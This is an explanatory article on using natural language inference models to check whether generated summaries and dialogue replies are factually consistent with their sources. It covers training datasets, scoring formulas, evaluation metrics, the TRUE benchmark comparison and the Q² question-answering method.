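# Natural language inference models as factual consistency checkers: what they detect and what they miss

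## Factual consistency and natural language inference: the basic terms

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Researchers designed it as a test of language understanding, and it was later used to check AI-generated text. A program that summarises a news article, or answers customers from a company's help pages, should not alter the information in those documents or add to it, but such programs sometimes do both. Comparing every output with its document by hand is slow. An NLI model, which is a classifier for the inference task, can do this automatically.

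Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate the errors in question with a news sentence about Ebola. Slightly reworded, it runs: "In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first vaccine for Ebola, five years after the initial outbreak in 2014." Suppose this sentence is the *source*, the text that an output should agree with, and three systems produce three outputs:

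- The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019.
- The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021.
- Merck makes the vaccine.

The source supports the first output. The second contains a *contradicted claim*, which the source shows to be false. The third contains an *unsupported claim*, which the source neither confirms nor refutes. An output is *factually consistent* only if the source supports all of its factual content, so one contradicted or unsupported claim makes even a long text inconsistent. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, made by Merck, in 2019" is inconsistent, although everything except the manufacturer is in the source.

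### Consistency with a source and truth in the world

The third output is true, since Merck does make the vaccine, but it is inconsistent because the source doesn't mention manufacturers. "Pfizer makes the vaccine", which is false, is inconsistent for the same reason. A summary can also be consistent with the source but false. The source sentence is wrong about the outbreak, because the first recorded outbreaks of Ebola were in 1976, so a summary that repeats 2014 repeats the error. A summary that corrects the year to 1976 is true, but it contradicts the source.

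In *TRUE*, which compared 12 consistency metrics on 11 datasets, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) made this strict reading explicit by counting only the information in the source. They argue that judging consistency with the real world would leave the task poorly defined, because the verdict would depend on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, were more lenient. They accepted additions from background knowledge if these were correct and improved the summary. One of their systems, summarising an article about the London mayoral election, correctly added the year 2016, which the article doesn't give. But when their annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the material from outside the articles was wrong. At that rate, treating every addition as an error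 would be wrong less than 10% of the time. The systems date from 2017 to 2020, and even among these, the one built on a pretrained model had the highest share of correct additions.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two standards for judging an answer. By the consistency standard, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference text does not entail. By the truth standard, it fails only if it contains a claim that the reference text contradicts, or a specific factual claim (a name, a date, a number) that is false. An answer that adds correct information to what the reference entails therefore fails only the consistency standard. Human annotators labelled 900 model-written answers by the truth standard, and an NLI model compared the same answers with short reference answers. They disagreed on 474 answers,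 and in 468 of those the NLI model had flagged an answer that the annotators judged correct. Many of these flags may be right by the consistency standard, but nobody labelled the answers that way, so the number of real inference mistakes among them is unknown.

The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction further. Many authors call all such errors *hallucinations*. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first meant text without grounding in the input and later came to include text that is false about the world. Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it; these match contradicted and unsupported claims. Maynez and colleagues use the same two words but sort hallucinations by where the material comes from. They classify a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London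 mayor" as intrinsic because it recombines terms from the article, even though the article does not establish whether Khan ever held the office. Other schemes keep the three-way split under new names, such as the "attributable", "extrapolatory" and "contradictory" statements in a scheme described in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026).

### What an NLI model takes in and returns

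An NLI model takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (the hypothesis cannot be true if the premise is) and neutral (neither). In consistency checking, the premise is normally the source and the hypothesis is the output or part of it. Q², a metric based on questions and answers, instead gives the NLI model two short answers to compare. The order of the texts matters. The full Ebola sentence entails "The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019", but the short sentence does not entail the full one because it doesn't mention the outbreak.

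Inside the model, the last step produces three raw numbers, z_E, z_C and z_N, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(E) = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_N))

The formulas for p(C) and p(N) have the same form, so the three probabilities always sum to one. For the Merck output, a good model might return 0.03 for entailment, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.95 for neutral (invented figures). *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, writes the entailment probability, which matters most, as P(entailment | premise = e, hypothesis = c), where e is a passage of evidence and c a claim. A value of 0.6 means that the model assigns a 60% probability to the entailment label, not that the evidence supports three fifths of the claim.

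The checker in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses an NLI model with 435 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the small language models it works alongside. Its training data combine five NLI collections, three of which come from the four datasets below.

The oldest of the four is the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It contains 570,152 sentence pairs built from photo captions. Workers read a caption without the photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were, in that order, "There are animals outdoors",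 "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same approach to build MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls.

FEVER comes closest to consistency checking. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning, and label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that a current model would misclassify, had others verify the ones that succeeded, then retrained the model and repeated the process. Three rounds produced about 163,000 training pairs, with premises of several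 sentences. RoBERTa, a strong model at the time, scored 92.6% on SNLI after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, but only 31.1% on the ANLI test, where guessing yields 33%. Adding FEVER and the ANLI training pairs raised the ANLI score to 53.7%.

The four datasets do not all follow the same rule on background knowledge. Writers for SNLI and MultiNLI were told to use what they knew about the world, while FEVER's annotators had to leave such knowledge out. Given a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer, FEVER's annotators were to label "Shakira is Canadian" as lacking enough information, because a person can hold two citizenships. A strict consistency check needs FEVER's rule, but a model trained on all four datasets has learned from examples produced under both rules.

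### From three labels to two

A checker that filters or flags outputs must give a yes-or-no answer, so entailment is usually treated as consistent, and neutral and contradiction as inconsistent. Any score that uses only the entailment probability already merges neutral and contradiction, because the probabilities sum to one and 1 − p(E) equals p(C) + p(N). Neutral must count as inconsistent whenever every claim needs support. The Merck output is neutral, so a checker that flagged only contradictions would pass it, along with the false version about Pfizer. *TRUE* applies this conversion to FEVER and similar datasets, treating supported claims as consistent and both refuted claims and those without enough information as inconsistent.

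Merging the neutral and contradiction labels also avoids a dispute over what counts as a contradiction. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" if both sentences describe the same event, but that the pair is otherwise neutral. Neither case is entailment, so the merged label is the same for both. The drawback is that a wrong date and a harmless addition also receive the same label.

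Factual consistency evaluation and NLI treat opinions and small talk differently. *TRUE* excludes both from factual content, so a consistent reply may include them. An NLI model processes the whole hypothesis, including these parts. In "Wow, I had no idea! The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019", the facts are correct, but the source does not entail the speaker's surprise, so the model may well return neutral. This matters mostly for conversation, where personal statements are common.

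Benchmarks handle the mismatch in different ways. The checker in *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, is instructed to ignore purely emotional support. BEGIN, a dialogue dataset, has a separate label for generic replies. *TRUE* counts these replies as inconsistent, which fits poorly with its own definition, while *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excludes them. The two studies' BEGIN scores therefore cover different sets of replies.

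### How researchers score a checker

Take ten outputs, eight of them inconsistent (I) and two consistent (C). A checker gives each a suspicion score, such as 1 − p(E), and the ranking from most to least suspicious is:

I I I C I I I | I C I

The bar is the threshold, and the checker flags everything to its left. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are inconsistent, here 6/7 or 0.86. *Recall* is the share of inconsistent outputs that the checker flags, here 6/8 or 0.75. The flagged C is a *false alarm*. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.80 for the inconsistent class. The consistent class has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.40. *Weighted F1* averages the two F1 scores in proportion to class size: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72.

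The other two measures need no threshold. *ROC AUC* is the probability that a random inconsistent output ranks as more suspicious than a random consistent one. The eight inconsistent and two consistent outputs form 16 such pairs, and 10 are in the right order, so ROC AUC is 0.625. *PR-AUC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each inconsistent output. Here the precisions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7, 7/8 and 8/10, which average 0.90.

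A "checker" that flags all ten outputs does no work at all. It compares as follows:

| Measure | The checker above | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1, inconsistent class | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ROC AUC | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| PR-AUC | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Flagging every output gives 80% precision because 80% of the outputs are inconsistent. Random scores would give the same precision, on average, at any threshold, so chance PR-AUC is also 0.80. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, state that chance PR-AUC equals the share of the class that the classifier should detect, while chance ROC AUC is always 0.5. A PR-AUC of 0.90 is therefore only a modest gain over chance here. If the task were to detect the two consistent outputs instead, chance PR-AUC would fall to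 0.20 and ROC AUC would not change.

Class balance varies widely between datasets. Consistent texts make up 10.2% of one dataset in *TRUE* and 81.6% of another, so chance PR-AUC for detecting inconsistency would be about 0.90 on the first and 0.18 on the second. *TRUE* reports ROC AUC, which allows comparison across such datasets but doesn't show what share of flags are wrong, which a user would notice. In an example from Saito and Rehmsmeier, a classifier catches 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. Its precision is 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but the same classifier's precision falls to 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives, meaning two in three flags are wrong.

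Kulkarni and colleagues tested a ready-made consistency scorer on one part of BEGIN where about 83% of the replies were hallucinated. With its threshold set to maximise weighted F1, the scorer flagged 2,949 of 2,950 replies. Because of this imbalance, it still reached a weighted F1 of 0.75, close to the 0.77 of a classifier trained on dialogues. Kulkarni and colleagues call such success a mirage. Yet they also give 0.50 as the random baseline for PR-AUC throughout, which is right for their balanced samples from HaluEval, another benchmark, but not for this part of BEGIN. With hallucinated replies as the class to detect, chance here is about 0.83, well above the scorer's PR-AUC of 0.65.

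## Scoring a text by entailment and contradiction

The simplest NLI checker gives the entire source and the entire output to the model in one pass. This whole-text NLI scoring takes four steps:

1. A program joins the two texts into one input, with the source as the premise and the output as the hypothesis. If the input is too long for the model, the program may cut it short. One detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, keeps at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the sentence that supports a claim falls outside the limit, even a perfect model has nothing to find.
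2. The NLI model returns the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral: p(E), p(C) and p(N).
3. A formula turns the three probabilities into one score.
4. The user ranks outputs by this score, or sets a threshold and flags every output on the wrong side of it.

The formula determines which errors the score can show. The table below applies five formulas to the three outputs about the Ebola vaccine, using invented probabilities for a model that judges all three correctly.

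| | "The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019" (supported) | "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021" (contradicted) | "Merck makes the vaccine" (unsupported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral probability, p(N) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Entailment, p(E) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| One minus entailment, 1 − p(E) | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Contradiction, p(C) | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Entailment minus contradiction, p(E) − p(C) | 0.95 | −0.91 | 0.01 |
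| Unverifiable, 1 − max(p(E), p(C)) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The usual score is the entailment probability. Subtracting it from one only reverses the ranking, and neither version distinguishes the wrong date from the missing manufacturer. *HalluScan* splits the output into claims and subtracts their mean entailment probability from one. A text that makes all three claims in the table has a mean of 0.34 and a score of 0.66.

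Only the wrong date has a high contradiction probability. The *OpenHalDet* detector uses this probability without a source text. It compares each sentence of an answer with other answers that the same language model gave to the same question. The sentence with the highest average contradiction probability determines the answer's score.

Entailment minus contradiction runs from −1 to 1 and places the unsupported claim near zero, between the other two. *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation* (Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2024) isolates unsupported claims with the formula in the last row. Because the three probabilities sum to one, this unverifiability score equals p(N) plus the smaller of p(E) and p(C). It stays close to the neutral probability unless entailment and contradiction both have substantial probability. For example, if each has a probability of 0.5,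 the score is 0.5 even though the neutral probability is zero.

This identity no longer holds when a checker compares a claim with each passage of the source separately, as many do. Oukelmoun and colleagues take the highest entailment probability that any passage gives and subtract the highest contradiction probability, which may come from a different passage. Suppose one passage entails a claim with probability 0.9 and another contradicts it with probability 0.8. The difference is 0.1, much like the score of an unsupported claim. But the unverifiability score is also 0.1, which indicates that the claim can be verified against the source.

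### Early models and what improved them

The first attempts to check summaries this way worked poorly. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tested whether entailment scores could pick a correct summary of a news article from five candidates. They scored each summary sentence by its highest entailment probability from any source sentence, then averaged these scores over the summary. They tried five NLI models on 107 articles that had both correct and incorrect candidates.

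Without any NLI model, the summariser's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Two of the NLI models raised this figure, to 45.8% and 51.4%, and two lowered it slightly, to 38.3% and 39.3%. Only BERT, the strongest of the five on standard NLI tests, lowered it substantially, to 28.0%. When the researchers applied one of the two slightly helpful models to 100 new articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

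A simpler test paired one correct and one incorrect sentence about the same source sentence. The models preferred the incorrect one in 32% to 43% of 373 cases. Guessing would be wrong in 50% of cases, and people were wrong in 16%. One source sentence reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A summariser turned this into "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave that sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shared words, since nearly every word of the false sentence appears in the source.

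In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) ran the same formula with newer models on six summary datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries a checker passes and the share of inconsistent ones it flags. Guessing scores 50%. An older type of model that Falke and colleagues had also used reached 56.9%. A pretrained model the size of BERT reached 66.6% with the same training data, and 69.5% when trained on MultiNLI instead. The best combination, a larger model trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC, reached 72.1%.

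VitaminC consists of claims paired with sentences from before and after a Wikipedia edit, so a small change in wording often decides whether the claim is true. Adding it to the training data raised whole-text scoring from 56.4% to 72.1%. Moving from a base-sized to a large model added only 1.3 points on average in the sentence-by-sentence tests. Much of the early poor performance therefore came from the models and their training data rather than from the idea of using entailment.

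### The *TRUE* comparison

*TRUE* tested the approach beyond summaries. It converted 11 existing datasets to one format, in which each example has a source, an output and a human yes-or-no label for consistency. Five datasets contain summaries, three contain dialogue replies, two contain claims for fact verification and one contains paraphrases. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether a metric ranks text generators in the same order as people do. A metric can do this and still judge single outputs poorly, so *TRUE* measured ROC AUC on individual examples.

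Its 12 metrics include word overlap, learned measures of similarity, question-and-answer methods and NLI. The whole-text checker is T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ANLI and scored by entailment probability. The sentence-level checker is the one from *SummaC*. BARTScore, the best of the remaining metrics, uses the probability a language model assigns to a text. The table gives ROC AUC multiplied by 100.

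| Method | Summaries (mean of 5) | Paraphrases | FEVER | VitaminC | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text NLI | 82.7 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 88.3 | 81.5 |
| Sentence-level NLI | 80.2 | 88.2 | excluded | excluded | 81.4 |
| Q² | 77.9 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| BARTScore | 71.0 | 77.5 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 72.2 |

The overall average covers nine datasets and weights them equally, so 235 news summaries count as much as 8,689 dialogue replies. It leaves out FEVER and VitaminC because the sentence-level model was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. It includes the three dialogue datasets, and whole-text NLI did less well on two of them.

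The top three methods are practically tied. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) resampled the data to estimate 95% confidence intervals for the same averages: 80.6 to 82.4 for whole-text NLI, 80.4 to 82.3 for sentence-level NLI and 79.7 to 81.7 for Q². All three lead BARTScore by far more than these margins. They also make different mistakes, and a simple average of their scores did better than any of them alone.

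Whole-text NLI did best on fact verification, with 93.2 on FEVER and 88.3 on VitaminC. These datasets closely resemble NLI training data in that people wrote or edited short claims, and the evidence is usually brief and on the same subject. The high scores do not show that the model can recognise a contradiction, because refuted claims and those without enough evidence share one label here. A model can score well by detecting that support is missing, even if it cannot distinguish the two cases.

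Model size also helped. A smaller T5 model with the same training averaged 76.8, 4.7 points below the 11-billion-parameter version. But Steen and colleagues started from a model with only 350 million parameters, trained on five NLI collections, that already averaged 79.8. They raised this to 83.2, above the 11-billion-parameter model, by adding irrelevant phrases to the training examples, averaging 15 slightly randomised runs, and replacing the entailment probability with entailment minus contradiction. A user without the hardware for an 11-billion-parameter model therefore loses little. Small models remain in use. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tests hallucination detectors that run on ordinary computers, and its NLI checkers belong to the same family as Steen and colleagues' starting model.

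### Why the contradiction label can mislead

Kang and colleagues compared the contradiction probability, which seems suited to finding contradicted claims, with the entailment probability on biographies written by a language model. For each sentence in an English and a Chinese sample, an annotator counted the facts that the person's Wikipedia article supported, contradicted or left open. The share of supported facts is the sentence's *support rate*. An NLI model then compared each sentence with every sentence of the article, and Kang and colleagues kept the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities.

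With the two languages combined, the entailment score had a correlation of 0.49 with the support rate. The contradiction score had a correlation of 0.08, though a good one would be strongly negative because contradiction should fall as support rises. Entailment minus contradiction had a correlation of 0.34, worse than entailment alone.

The gap is smaller in English, where the correlations were 0.31 for entailment and −0.14 for contradiction. The English contradiction score was slightly better at detecting sentences with at least one unsupported fact, with a PR-AUC of 0.92 against 0.90 for entailment (chance was 0.83). The sample was also small, at 111 sentences, so the English figures favour entailment only weakly, unlike the combined figures.

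Low entailment should be a better sign of an error than high contradiction, because a contradicted claim is not entailed, whether the model labels it contradiction or neutral. Suppose the model gives the claim with the wrong vaccine date probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.45 for contradiction and 0.53 for neutral. A checker that flags contradiction probabilities above 0.5 misses the error, while one minus the entailment probability is still 0.98.

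NLI models also label sentences as contradictory when they have nothing to do with each other. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, trace this to the training data. In SNLI, the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" is paired with the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction, which is right only if both sentences describe the same scene, as with the boats that sank in the Atlantic and the Pacific. Training on such pairs does little to teach a model to recognize an irrelevant premise.

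Chen and colleagues tested NLI models on 1,143 pairs of a claim and a Wikipedia sentence, most of them unrelated. A model trained on five NLI datasets found 92% of the true contradictions, but only 16% of the pairs it labeled contradictions were correct. In one case, an older NLI model labeled "Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits" as contradicting a sentence about exploration for rare-earth elements. Precision for entailment was also low, at 26%. Still, whatever the training data, the models ranked entailments more accurately than contradictions. The difference was largest for models trained on a single dataset. With SNLI alone, ROC AUC was 97 for entailment and 72 for contradiction.

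These precision figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Chen and colleagues chose only pairs that an earlier model had labelled as entailment or contradiction. True contradictions are also scarce in ordinary text. *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a dataset that compares statements across real documents, contains few, and its creators suspect this is partly because it is often hard to tell whether two documents describe the same event.

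Searching a long source makes false contradictions more likely. If each irrelevant sentence independently had a 2% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one over 100 sentences would be 87%. Kang and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this because it keeps the highest contradiction probability from an entire Wikipedia article. Their average scores for the English biographies imply a mean contradiction score of about 0.76, while the unverifiability score averaged only 0.19. Yet in the annotated sample, 50% of the facts were unverifiable and 15% were contradicted. Some of the high contradiction scores are probably correct, since a sentence contained almost five facts on average and a single wrong one is enough, but false contradictions would produce the same pattern.

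Other studies found the contradiction label more useful. On the *TRUE* datasets, Steen and colleagues gave the model the whole source at once, and nearly every output it classified as a contradiction was inconsistent. About 2,700 consistent outputs had an entailment probability near zero, but the model classified almost all of them as neutral. Subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability separates these outputs from the contradictions, and doing so raised the average ROC AUC by 1.9 points. Most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, where consistent replies often contain remarks that the source doesn't entail. On the summary and paraphrase datasets, the mean gain was only 0.4 points.

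Laban and colleagues trained versions of their checker that used different NLI labels. With two of three NLI models, a version that used only contradiction matched one that used only entailment, and with the third it was 1.9 points behind. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, compared five formulas and found that the negative of the contradiction probability worked best for checking a summary against its source. Their tests included summaries in which they changed a number or a name, or added a negation. Such changes usually contradict the source while staying on the same subject, which is the case NLI training data covers best.

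The results are compatible if the reliability of the contradiction label depends on the premise. A high contradiction probability is good evidence of an error when the source is short and clearly about the same thing as the output, but much weaker evidence when a checker searches many loosely related passages. In either case, a low contradiction probability is little evidence that a claim is supported, because unsupported claims get low probabilities too, so entailment is the safer choice for a single score.

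### Unsupported claims and single facts

Kang and colleagues conclude that NLI scores detect errors well when the source can confirm or refute a claim, and poorly when it can do neither. The unverifiability score correlated at only 0.28 with the share of unverifiable facts in a sentence. In detecting sentences with at least one such fact, its PR-AUC was 0.72, against a chance level of 0.61.

However, their support rate falls whenever a fact lacks support for any reason, and far more facts were unverifiable than contradicted. The entailment score could hardly have reached a correlation of 0.49 without responding to unverifiable facts as well. The unverifiability score does badly at telling these facts apart from contradicted ones. False contradictions would also explain this, since a high contradiction probability lowers the unverifiability score. A user who only wants to know whether a sentence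 is supported can ignore the distinction, but an editor needs it to decide whether to correct a claim or look for another source.

Kang and colleagues also tested 102 sentences that each stated a single fact. The correlation between entailment and support fell from 0.49 to 0.35, and PR-AUC for detecting unsupported facts fell from 0.95 to 0.64. Much of the drop in PR-AUC occurred because the chance level fell from 0.83 to 0.44, since a sentence with one fact is far less likely to contain an error than a sentence with five. Even so, the score achieved 71% of the possible improvement over chance on the longer sentences and only 36% on single facts. The evidence is less clear in English alone, where the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.33. For unverifiable single facts, the unverifiability score was barely better than chance (0.27, compared with 0.25 for chance).

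*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) found an even weaker link between NLI scores and unsupported claims in medical summaries. Three language models summarised 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small NLI model took the trial record as premise and each summary sentence as hypothesis, and the mean entailment probability was the summary's main score. To validate the scores, one annotator graded 51 summaries on six aspects from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). Unsupported claims were the most serious problem, with an average grade of 1.55.

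The entailment score had a correlation of 0.30 with the overall human grade (p = 0.030) and −0.06 with the grade for unsupported claims (p = 0.686). The latter was the weakest correlation between any NLI score and any aspect. Because the sample had only 51 items, the 95% interval for that correlation is wide, from about −0.34 to 0.22, so a modest positive relationship is still possible. One annotator assigned all the grades, so it is unknown how closely a second annotator would have agreed.

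The contradiction score correlated most strongly with the grade for selective reporting, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.66. A grade of 3 means a balanced summary, so summaries with higher contradiction scores tended to receive better grades. Williams takes the correlation as a sign that the score is sensitive to one-sided summaries, but unless Williams reversed the score's scale, the correlation is in the wrong direction to support that.

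The NLI model probably failed on unsupported claims because it gave low entailment scores to almost everything. Mean entailment was between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three language models, although the annotator gave the same kind of summaries an average of 2.29 out of 3 for factual accuracy. If supported sentences also score close to zero, a low score cannot single out the unsupported ones. Williams offers a different explanation, that a plausible invention receives a normal entailment score because it does not contradict the trial record. But a good NLI model would give such a sentence a low entailment probability, as with the Merck example.

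## How Q² checks a response with questions and answers

Q² checks an output piece by piece. It generates questions from the output, looks for the answers in the source, and uses an NLI model to compare them with the output's answers. Whole-text NLI scoring, by contrast, gives the output a single score that doesn't show which claim lowered it. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues introduced the method in *Q²* (2021) for dialogue systems that base their responses on a given text, such as a sentence from Wikipedia.

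### Earlier question-based metrics

The idea came from work on summaries. If a summary agrees with its source, a question about the summary should have the same answer in both texts. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) turned this principle into an automatic metric. The program hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, and a language model writes the question that the hidden words answer. "Sally was born in 1958", with the year hidden, becomes "When was Sally born?" A second model then answers the question from the source article. The score is the F1 between that answer and the hidden words, averaged over the questions. Here precision and recall count shared words instead of flagged outputs.

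At about the same time, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a similar metric called QAGS. It generates 20 questions about each summary and answers them twice, once from the article and once from the summary. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its scores correlated at 0.55 with human judgments, against 0.30 for the best word-overlap metric. On BBC summaries, which reword their articles more freely, the correlation was only 0.17. Wang and colleagues also ran QAGS on Falke and colleagues' 373 sentence pairs. It ranked the incorrect sentence higher in 28% of pairs, less often than any of the five NLI models in their test.

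Word overlap is a crude way to compare answers. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of their question-answer pairs by hand and found that F1 penalised correct answers in 16% of cases. In one case, the two answers were "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump", which have an F1 of 0.4 if every word counts. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) point out in *QuestEval* that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" have an F1 of zero because they share no words.

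QuestEval avoids the problem in only one half of its score. That half generates questions from the source to test whether the summary covers the important content, so the summary only has to contain some answer. The other half generates questions from the summary to test consistency. Because a summary can answer a question wrongly, this half has to check that the answers from the source and the summary agree, and Scialom and colleagues kept F1 for that comparison. The consistency half alone correlated better with human consistency ratings than the combined score did (0.47 against 0.42 to 0.44).

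Q² likewise generates questions only about the output, so it misses anything the output leaves out. Its main change is to compare answers using an NLI model, so that "US" can match "United States".

### The steps and the scoring rule

For each response, Q² works as follows:

1. The language-processing program spaCy marks all named entities and noun phrases in the response. Each marked span is the answer to a question not yet written.
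2. A question generator, the language model T5 fine-tuned on questions about Wikipedia passages, writes five candidate questions for each span.
3. An answering model tries each question on the response itself. If its answer differs from the marked span in any way, Q² discards the question. This *round-trip check* removes questions that are garbled or that ask about something else. Q² also discards questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or contain "my" or "your", because opinions and personal remarks need no support from the source. For each span, it keeps the highest-ranked question that remains.
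4. The same answering model now tries the remaining questions on the source. It either copies a piece of the source as its answer or returns "no answer". The model can do this because its training data, a collection called SQuAD 2.0, include unanswerable questions.
5. If both texts give an answer and the wording differs, an NLI model compares the two. The premise is the question followed by the source's answer, and the hypothesis is the question followed by the response's answer.
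6. Q² averages the scores of all questions.

Written as a formula, the score s(q) of a question q is:

s(q) = 1, if the two answers are identical or the NLI model predicts entailment

s(q) = 0, if the source has no answer or the NLI model predicts contradiction

s(q) = F1 of the two answers, if the NLI model predicts neutral

The score of a response with n questions is the mean:

Q² = (s(q₁) + s(q₂) + … + s(qₙ)) / n

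Q² includes the question in both the premise and the hypothesis to give the NLI model some context. In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the response gives "LA" as the place where the Red Hot Chili Peppers were formed, and the source has "Los Angeles". The premise is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles", and the hypothesis is the same question followed by "LA".

Q² uses a RoBERTa NLI model trained only on SNLI. SNLI consists of full sentences about photos, so a question with a two-word answer is unfamiliar input. But the shared question keeps both texts short and on the same subject, and contradiction labels are most reliable for such pairs.

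The rule uses the predicted label, not the probabilities, and treats neutral differently from contradiction, which makes it more lenient than the strict standard for consistency. Suppose a response mentions the "first Ebola vaccine" and its source only an "Ebola vaccine". The source's answer does not entail the response's, so a good NLI model returns neutral. Two of the three words in the response's answer match, which gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. The unsupported word "first" therefore lowers the question's score by only a fifth.

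### Coffee and giant pandas

Honovich and colleagues trace two inconsistent responses through the algorithm. Each response may have produced other questions, but they give only one for each.

| Step | Coffee | Giant panda |
|---|---|---|
| Response | "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans." | "i do know that they are reliant on vulnerable species!" |
| Source | "Coffee is slightly acidic and has a stimulating effect on humans" | "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species." |
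| Marked span | coffee | vulnerable species |
| Question | What is very acidic? | What are they reliant on? |
| Answer from the response | coffee (passes the round-trip check) | vulnerable species (passes) |
| "I", "you", "my" or "your" in the question | no | no |
| Answer from the source | no answer | conservation |
| NLI comparison | not needed | "conservation" against "vulnerable species", each after the question |
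| Score of the question | 0 | 0 |

The error in the coffee response is the word "very", which is outside every marked span. Q² detects it only because the generator copied "very" into a question about coffee and the answering model found nothing very acidic in the source. A less accurate answering model would have returned "Coffee", which matches the span, assuming the comparison ignores capital letters, and the question would have scored 1.

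The second sentence of the response is correct, and it also affects the final score. If that sentence produced two questions that each scored 1, the mean would be 0.67, and the response would pass at a threshold of 0.5. Averaging can hide an error this way in any text with several claims.

In the panda example, the response says that pandas rely on other species, when they rely on conservation. The answering model correctly links "they" in the question to pandas and returns "conservation". The NLI model then runs, but only a mistaken entailment label could have changed the score. A contradiction label gives 0, and so does a neutral label, because "conservation" and "vulnerable species" share no words. Plain word overlap would have caught this error for the same reason.

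### When no question survives

If a response contains no usable span, or all its questions fail the checks, Q² uses whole-text NLI scoring instead, giving 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. This happened with 6% to 8% of the responses that Honovich and colleagues labelled for their main test, and it is more common in small talk.

The paper is inconsistent about which text is the premise and which is the hypothesis. Its description of the fallback has the response as the premise and the source as the hypothesis. The experiments section introduces whole-text NLI as a rival method, with the source as the premise and the response as the hypothesis, and says that the fallback uses exactly the same settings. The instructions for running the rival method in Honovich's code repository *q-squared* have the response as the premise, which suggests that the experiments used that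 order.

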